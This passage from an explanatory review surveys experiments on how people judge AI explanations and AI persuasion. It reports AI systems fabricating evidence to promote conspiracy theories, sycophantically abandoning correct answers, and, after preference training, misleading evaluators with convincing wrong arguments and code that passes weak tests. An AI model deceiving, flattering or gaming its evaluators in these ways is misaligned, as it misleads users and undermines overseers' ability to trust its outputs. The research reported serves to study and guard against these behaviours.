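| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

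The negative values of $d'$ mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually sounded more plausible. The differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

Explanations lowered the threshold for accepting an answer ($c$) by about a quarter of a point, with or without sources. Their effect on sensitivity ($d'$) was small and changed direction when sources were present, so it could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, explanations mostly persuaded people rather than helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, sources raised $d'$ by about half a point and hardly changed $c$. They made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong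 ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions, which are one of the few ways a user can test an AI's reasons. Without an explanation or sources, participants said they would follow up on 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%.

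The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't click. People who click may be more careful anyway, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of reading a source. All the sources in the experiment were real and mostly accurate.

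Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time after a contradictory explanation, 83% after a consistent one, and about 73% with no explanation. So a contradiction seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but participants still usually agreed with the wrong answer. With only three such questions, other differences between the questions could have contributed to the result.

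### Longer explanations and more persuasive ones

People may judge an explanation partly by its length. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an AI's answers to trivia and exam questions were correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants couldn't see. In an invented example, the model gives its answer a 46% chance of being right, but a person who reads its explanation thinks the chance is 95%.

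People who read the AI's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. They were also more confident when an explanation was longer, even if the answer was no more accurate. The model's internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did, so its explanations left out useful information that the model had.

Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording of the explanations to the model's confidence, so that an explanation opened by expressing doubt if confidence was low. People's estimates became more accurate on average, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the problem with fluent explanations comes partly from how developers have models write them. But matching wording to confidence can't help when the model is confident and wrong.

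An experiment with 320 people found no trend towards more forceful arguments lowering the threshold further. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), participants used a table of facts to predict whether a student had passed a class, or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

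The explanations made no detectable difference to participants' accuracy. They did affect how often people followed the AI, but only the neutral version clearly increased this compared with showing the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The extremely persuasive version, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, seems to have put some people off. Participants also took much longer to decide after reading it. This looks like vigilance towards a speaker who is trying too hard to persuade, but it didn't detectably improve their accuracy.

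In an unplanned analysis that they present as exploratory, Marusich and colleagues also looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they had some ability to tell the difference. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and people's ability to tell them apart appeared to shrink. This happened even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision, which had made people more careful in the experiment by Jones and colleagues.

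Checking the argument could reveal little in this task, because an explanation could have no flaw even when the prediction was wrong. For example, an explanation might be that a student will pass because he studies a lot, has never failed a class and wants to go to university. Each fact is already in the table, and the conclusion is reasonable, but some students like that fail.

### When the AI has left something out

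Sometimes a reader knows something important that the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading the AI's reasoning. Their 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted which candidates a company would hire. In the first 20 rounds, participants and the AI both saw ratings for each candidate's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this rating.

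Participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Before the recommendation, some saw only the message "AI is thinking", while others saw a brief or an extensive version of the AI's reasoning. In the rounds where participants knew more than the AI, those who saw no reasoning agreed with it 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw brief reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw extensive reasoning.

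Participants did use the extra rating, which raised their accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with the brief version and 15.0 with the extensive one. Chen and colleagues infer that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. But part of the difference probably arose because reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the first 20 rounds, when agreeing with the AI was a good policy, and so left less room for improvement. The agreement results are harder to explain this way. A page of reasoning about education and experience made people more willing to accept a recommendation that ignored personality fit, even though the reasoning contained no information about fit.

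The extensive version contained about three times as much reasoning as the brief one but was hardly more persuasive. This seems to conflict with the finding that longer explanations make people more confident, but the two experiments measured different things. Extra length could make people surer of a decision without changing it.

People are also bad at noticing gaps when they are looking for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a scenario with a picture. The researchers started with sound explanations and edited some to leave out an important step, include a contradiction, or mention something that wasn't in the scenario. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

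| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

If we treat reports of errors in sound explanations as false alarms, the same formula gives a $d'$ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text, but they have to think of a missing step themselves. Sperber and colleagues' account of the argument check predicts this weakness, since it holds that people notice a problem mainly when the text itself brings the conflicting belief to mind. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to state.

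Missing steps matter more in practice than the other errors because they are the most common. Park and colleagues examined unedited explanations from six AI models and found that missing steps were the main error in all six models. People who didn't notice an error agreed with the AI's verdict about as much as people who had read a sound explanation.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Participants reported an error 50% of the time when the explanation used words like "might" and "perhaps", and 41% of the time when it used words like "definitely" and "obvious". The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny, but these averages appear to include sound explanations as well as flawed ones. A confident tone may have raised people's threshold for reporting an error, whether or not there was one, without changing their ability to tell flawed explanations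 from sound ones.

### Law-school logic questions

One recent experiment found a large benefit. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which American law schools use to select students. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Each student saw the AI's answers alone, with the AI's own explanations, with explanations by human experts, or with the probability that the AI assigned to each option. Each of these four groups had 20 students.

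The table shows how often students chose the right answer overall, how often they agreed with the AI when it was right, and how often they recovered from its mistakes. To recover, a student had to reject the AI's wrong answer and choose the right one.

| What students saw | Overall accuracy | Agreed when AI was right | Recovered when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
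| AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations were much more likely than those who didn't to agree with it when it was right, and also more likely to correct it when it was wrong. They were the only group to score higher than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. If the explanations had merely been persuasive, students would have agreed with the AI more but corrected its mistakes less.

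The published figures don't give $F$, because a student who rejected the AI's wrong answer could still have picked another wrong one. But they do show that students with AI explanations accepted at most 52.5% of the wrong answers, so their $d'$ was at least 1.17. To reach a $d'$ of 1.17, students who saw only the answer would have had to accept fewer than 20% of the wrong answers and then choose some other wrong option more than half the time. That is hard to believe, so the explanations almost certainly raised sensitivity in this group.

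The experiment was small, and a rough 95% interval for the gain in recovery runs from about 5 to 35 points, even if we ignore that each student answered several questions. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which suggests that one of them is a copying error. The gain in accuracy is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but the size of the gain in recovery is much less certain. Even with explanations, students corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

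### Does checkable reasoning explain the difference?

The obvious explanation is that people can check reasoning about a logic question, as we would expect from Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. Suppose a passage says that everyone who voted for a plan lives downtown and that Rivera lives downtown, and concludes that Rivera voted for the plan. Asked what is wrong with this argument, an AI answers that the argument relies on too small a sample. A student can reread the passage and see that it doesn't generalise from a sample. She needs no outside knowledge, whereas someone who reads that skin contains more water than lungs can't check this by reasoning alone.

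Other evidence from similar questions suggests that being able to check an explanation against the passage isn't enough. Expert explanations of the same ten questions helped much less than the AI's. Cohen and colleagues took these expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues, who also used LSAT questions and found that explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. The experts had explained only the correct options, so Bansal and colleagues wrote the justifications for the wrong ones themselves. Those justifications may have been less useful than a current model's, but readers could check them against the passage in the same way.

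The format of the AI's explanations may have mattered as much as the subject. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on every answer option, including how it related to the argument. In the Rivera example, students would have read the AI's case for its own answer, and also a comment that another option describes an argument that confuses "everyone who voted lives downtown" with "everyone who lives downtown voted". A student could recognise that this option fits the passage better, even though the AI hadn't chosen it. If the AI explained only its own choice, she would have to work out the alternative herself.

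A pilot study by Bansal and colleagues gives this idea some support, though on a different task. They used highlighting to explain an AI's verdicts on whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Highlighting only the words that supported a verdict made people rely more on wrong verdicts. The increase was smaller when the highlighting also included words that pointed the other way, but overall accuracy was no higher than with one-sided highlighting.

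Cohen and colleagues also tested 100 students on visual puzzles in which they had to choose the shape that completes a pattern. Students chose correctly 25% of the time alone and between 54% and 61% of the time when they saw the AI's answer, but adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to that answer made no detectable difference. Students who read an explanation recovered from only 16% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups were not quite significant (p = 0.055).

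In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was about 49% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the explanation did not change their accuracy.

A visual puzzle also contains everything needed to check an answer. If an AI writes that each row has one more triangle than the last, a reader can count the triangles. But she has to translate sentences into shapes, like the participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiment who got directions in words instead of a highlighted path. Comparing the explanation with the question takes less work in the logic questions, because the passage, the options and the explanation are all in words.

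We can't tell how much of the difference this accounts for. The explanations for the visual puzzles came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes needed help counting the shapes. It was asked only for the logic behind the best choice, not to comment on every option. Motivation is an unlikely cause, because the students in both experiments came from similar backgrounds and earned the same amount for each right answer. To separate the other possible causes, someone would have to test people on the same logic questions, with explanations of only the AI's chosen option and with explanations of every option.

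## Does AI persuade by sound facts and arguments?

In most of the experiments so far, people read a short explanation of one answer. In others, people argued with a chatbot for several minutes, and these conversations often changed their minds. A listener who changes her mind because of good evidence is using the argument check as she should. But if false claims with specific names, figures and studies would change her mind just as readily, she is responding to claims that look like evidence, whether or not they are true.

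In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The distinction is hard to apply when the reason is a statistic that the listener can read but can't verify.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change conspiracy believers' minds had used evidence that was too weak or too general. Many psychologists have thought instead that conspiracy theories meet their believers' psychological needs. If believers at some level want to believe, facts should hardly affect them. Costello and colleagues asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons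 for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons.

The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. People with deeply entrenched beliefs changed their minds to some extent, and belief in unrelated conspiracies fell too.

The published data contained errors. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues corrected the data in September 2026, and the reduction in belief among the 2,044 people in the main analyses is still about 20%. Retraction Watch reports in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result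 twice. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, found a similar effect for beliefs deeply rooted in religious and ethnic prejudice.

### Taking the conversation apart

A chatbot might persuade believers through something other than evidence. They might defer to a machine that seems neutral, open up to a partner who doesn't judge them, or give in after several long replies. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these possibilities by changing one feature at a time. The first experiment had 1,290 participants, who were on average about 82% confident in their theory at the start.

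| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers reveal that the AI will try to persuade | 9.1 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective than the standard one. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's reasons reduced it by 11.8, and a chat about something unrelated reduced it by 1.4. Most of the effect therefore doesn't depend on going back and forth with the AI.

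In the experiments on moral advice, removing the reasons made much less difference, probably because readers already knew the main ones. By contrast, a person who believes the moon landing was faked may never have heard a good answer to her favourite piece of evidence.

The experiment could only detect fairly large differences, of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed a smaller effect of revealing the AI's aim. The version that revealed this aim was 1.8 points less effective than the standard version after adjustment for initial belief, but the true difference could be anywhere from 6 points less to 2.5 points more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that revealing an AI's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, by an estimated 2 points or more on every one of 60 British policy questions, whereas labelling it as an AI had little effect. The two results are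 compatible. People do seem to use information about a speaker's motives, as the source check requires, but knowing the motive removes only part of the AI's persuasive effect.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that a brief intervention gives some protection. But a warning may only make people harder to persuade in general, so that they reject good arguments too.

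Trust in AI also made a modest difference. When Costello and colleagues combined three experiments, each extra step on a seven-point trust scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. But people with fairly low trust still changed by nearly 11 points, so deference to AI can't explain most of the effect.

People may also test an AI's reasons less actively than a person's. In studies that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no clear difference of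 this kind, perhaps because people already care about defending a conspiracy theory they believe.

In the version without facts, the AI had to give up reasoning as well as evidence, and it told many more stories instead. The comparison shows that factual argument mattered, but it leaves open whether the claims had to be true, because false claims could also make an argument factual in this sense.

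### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, therefore had AI argue either for or against a conspiracy theory. Each of the 3,996 American participants chose a theory they were unsure about. They started near the middle of the belief scale, so both kinds of argument had plenty of room to move them, which avoids the problem with Danry and colleagues' comparison of honest and deceptive explanations.

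The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models and explicitly allowed them to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker rated the AI's claims. The table shows how much beliefs changed, in points out of 100.

| Model | Rise when AI argued for the theory | Fall when AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
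|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

Unless the researchers told it to be truthful, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at debunking them, even though nearly all the theories were false. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than other participants rated the arguments against it, and they didn't consider the AI that argued for it more biased.

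These averages don't show how many people changed their minds by a large amount. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. False arguments persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while true ones more often led people to largely abandon it. We wouldn't expect this difference if people couldn't tell true arguments from false ones at all.

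The effects of the false arguments were also reversible. After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they were told that the AI had misled them and its claims were corrected. Belief fell by 19 points and ended about 6 points below where it had started. This shows that people were still open to evidence, but not that they could have found the errors themselves.

### What happens when the AI has to be truthful

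Instructing the AI to be truthful reduced its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, without clearly weakening its arguments against them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it once it began presenting accurate facts. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points in those conversations.

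The remaining conversations must have raised belief by about 8 points on average to produce the overall rise of 4.6. By this rough calculation, a little under half of the reduction came from the AI changing sides. The rest came from conversations in which the AI argued for the conspiracy but had a weaker case because it couldn't invent evidence.

An AI can mislead people with true statements. Even in the conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI's arguments for conspiracies raised belief in them by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. David Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

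Suppose you think that a theory has an even chance of being true, and an AI gives you ten true facts about it. Each is 1.2 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. If the facts are independent and the AI hasn't selected them to suit its case, you should become 86% confident:

$$P(\text{theory}\mid\text{ten facts}) = \frac{1.2^{10}}{1.2^{10}+1} \approx 0.86.$$

But if the AI went through several hundred facts and kept the ten that fitted, you should hardly become more confident, because a search that large could find ten suspicious-looking facts about almost any event. Every sentence passes a fact-check, and the flaw is in how the AI chose the facts, which you can't see from the conversation.

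Newer models differ in whether they will argue for a conspiracy theory. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to argue for one, it mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. This protection came from how OpenAI had built the model, not from participants' own checks.

Participants were more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had them write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. The proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for it, the proportion rose by at most 9 points for any model, and no increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people were cautious because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The posts were hypothetical, but the difference fits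 the idea that people check more carefully when a mistake would harm them.

### Which methods make AI more persuasive

Political issues allow a broader test, because an AI can argue for many positions and make thousands of different claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models. They measured persuasion as the difference in opinion, on a 100-point scale, between people who had a conversation and people who didn't.

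Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Developers' later training of a model could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would be most persuasive, then used it to choose from at least 12 candidates. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive.

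Telling the AI about someone's initial views, or training it on details such as age and political leaning, added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect on average. This counts against the popular idea that AI persuades by exploiting what it knows about each person.

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the instructions they gave the models. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values or to use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens and draws out the other person's experiences, worked less well than that basic instruction.

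The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this. Each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. The researchers varied the models and instructions but not the number of claims by itself, so something else that comes with more claims could be responsible.

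### Why persuasive AI was less accurate

The claims were fairly accurate overall. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 of them, and it rated 81% as more accurate than inaccurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

But accuracy tended to fall when persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was more persuasive than the other version of GPT-4o, and its accuracy was 12.5 percentage points lower. Choosing the most persuasive reply also made the openly available models slightly less accurate. Training them to imitate earlier successful conversations made them more accurate but no more persuasive.

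With the most persuasive combination of methods, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. These figures imply that people in the most persuasive conversations heard about three times as many accurate claims as average, but also about seven times as many inaccurate ones, which made it harder to know which claims to believe.

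The false claims may be a by-product of making many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. However, the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. After the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, a larger number of inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion either. False claims apparently gave the AI no special advantage, but whether people resisted them matters more for assessing vigilance.

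### Beating champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose their issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points more. Participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI, so an AI label can't explain the difference.

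The AI wrote nearly 300 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how the faster AI had beaten them. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it.

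Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims in a conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. If people had discounted the inaccurate claims, we would expect the number of accurate claims to be the better predictor. With only 13 groups, this comparison alone isn't very convincing.

But participants showed almost no sign of noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

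Speed may have contributed by leaving less time to think of objections. In ordinary conversation, a listener can stop the speaker and question one point before hearing the next. Someone who gets ten claims at once can still question any of them, but probably won't question most of them.

### Evidence or the look of evidence?

Some of the best-known results don't show whether people weigh the AI's evidence or are only impressed that there is some. Either could explain why removing facts and reasons weakens the AI's effect, and why persuasion is linked to the number of claims. To tell the two apart, we need results in which the quality of the evidence changes as well as its quantity.

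The findings on accuracy support the second reading. An AI that argued for false theories with false evidence was about as persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell when a political persuader was making things up.

The truthfulness instruction is harder to explain that way. GPT-4o could still write fluent, confident arguments full of specific facts, but those facts didn't support the conspiracies as well, and people were less persuaded. The debunking experiments also give a reason to doubt that persuasion depends only on the number of claims. Halving the length of the AI's replies cut the number of claims from 26 to 18, which at 0.3 points per claim should have made the AI about 2.6 points less persuasive. But its estimated effect was 2.7 points larger than the standard version's, with an interval from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger. The 0.3 figure comes from British political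 issues and may not apply to conspiracy theories, or extra claims may matter less when there are already many. Even so, a few facts that answer a believer's own reasons may persuade as well as a longer list.

The results make more sense if we separate two parts of the argument check. People seem reasonably good at judging whether claims would support a conclusion if true, as Trouche and colleagues found, but they usually can't tell from the conversation whether the claims are true, as with the three drug trials.

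In these conversations, people therefore fall short mostly in checking the source. They accept the AI's factual claims without much evidence that it deserves to be trusted on them, then reason fairly sensibly from those claims. This isn't foolish when about four in five claims are accurate, but the quality of people's conclusions then depends heavily on whether the AI, or whoever instructs it, is honest.

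A cleaner test would give people the same argument with either true or false figures, making both sets equally plausible and equally favourable to the conclusion. If people can judge the reasoning but not the facts, both versions should persuade them about equally.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

AI can out-argue champion debaters, but its largest persuasive effects come from people whom researchers paid to have the conversation, so they may not refute Mercier's view that mass persuasion mostly fails. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used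 an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The covert persuasion may have had less effect than the open conversation because users encountered little of it, rather than because they detected and resisted it. The average effect would be the same if covert arguments reached about 9% of users and were as effective as an open conversation, or if they reached everyone and were about a tenth as effective. Timing may also have contributed, because the open conversation came at the end, when some of the covert arguments would have been weeks old.

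The result counts against one fear about the source check, that people's main defence is noticing when a speaker is trying to persuade them. If that were so, a chatbot that hid its aim should have had a large advantage. Any advantage it gained was too small to make up for the lack of a sustained argument, and the open conversation was effective even though its purpose was much easier to see.

Velez and colleagues give the more practical explanation that a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. They think survey experiments therefore probably overstate the danger to democracy. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates receiving a message from accepting it. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one voter in a hundred has it, the average voter moves by 0.1 points.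 An advert that moves people by half a point and reaches half of voters moves the average voter by 0.25 points.

Conversations should still persuade better than adverts, because a chatbot can supply the arguments that Mercier thinks adverts lack. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that AI models outperformed standard campaign adverts in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. The effects were smaller on a choice that people had probably thought about more. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued for him.

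Most of the effect on policy views also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations with debaters, canvassers and AI. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect therefore lasted at least as well as the humans'. Psychologists generally expect opinions that people form without much thought to fade faster, so this is some evidence that people had thought about what the AI told them, though the remaining effects are too small for a precise comparison.

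Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that, despite these results, there is no evidence so far that AI persuasion has a large influence in the real world. That fits Mercier's view of mass persuasion, but it is less reassuring about AI explanations. A person who asks an AI whether a supplement is safe has already chosen to read its answer, so the chatbot doesn't need to find an audience or steer the conversation. She may also know nothing that conflicts with the answer.

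## Does training make wrong explanations harder to catch?

Developers use people's ratings of an AI's answers to decide how the model should write, but these raters are often no better placed than users to spot a mistake. If raters reward answers that merely convince them, training could unintentionally produce explanations that get past the argument check.

### How preference training works

Developers first train a model to predict text, which gives them a base model. They usually then train it to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. (Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.)

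Training on human ratings rewards correct answers only as far as raters can recognise them. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is right has to choose on some other basis, such as which sounds more confident or agrees with what she already thinks.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can magnify a small bias of this kind. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference training.) In their idealised version, training changes the probability of each answer $y$ according to its reward $r(y)$:

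$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and the base model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise. Raters choose agreement in 60% of comparisons. With the usual kind of reward model, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^\beta$, because 60 to 40 is 1.5 to 1. If $\beta$ is 1, the model will agree 39% of the time. If $\beta$ is 5, it will agree 76% of the time, although the raters' preference was mild.

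The same arithmetic applies to anything raters slightly prefer, including a confident argument for a wrong answer. But this kind of training can only amplify what the model already does, so it has little to amplify if the base model almost never agrees with the mistake.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-documented result of this bias. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

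A sycophantic answer is hard to catch with the argument check, because an answer that repeats the reader's own mistake won't conflict with anything she believes.

Later research suggests that preference training is only part of the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of fairly small models, from base models to finished assistants. Adding a claim about the answer to a question already influenced every base model, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than its base model.

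When the user named a different answer, most of the trained models gave up answers they had held firmly about as often as ones they had held loosely. This undermines a natural way of testing a speaker, which is to challenge what she says. When a person backs down, you have some reason to think she wasn't sure, but you learn much less when one of these models does.

Sycophancy research mostly measures what models write. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this research doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers, so it can't show how often users notice sycophancy.

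### Did training teach models to mislead their evaluators?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people. They used preference training on one model that answered questions about long stories and another that wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and could see both the story and the model's argument. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

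Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. Readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. When Wen and colleagues used a reward model based on more general preferences, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. The share of wrong programs that were accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

The readers' overall error rate rose from 43% to 59% with the first reward model and from 41% to 48% with the second. About half of the answers were right, so a greater willingness to accept answers would have had little effect on the error rate by itself. The readers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, must also have fallen.

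Training removed some of the flaws that people notice. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or invented evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programmers usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, and Wen and colleagues had imitated this by rewarding the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests. The trained model's wrong programs often passed the programmers' tests too, and were harder to read.

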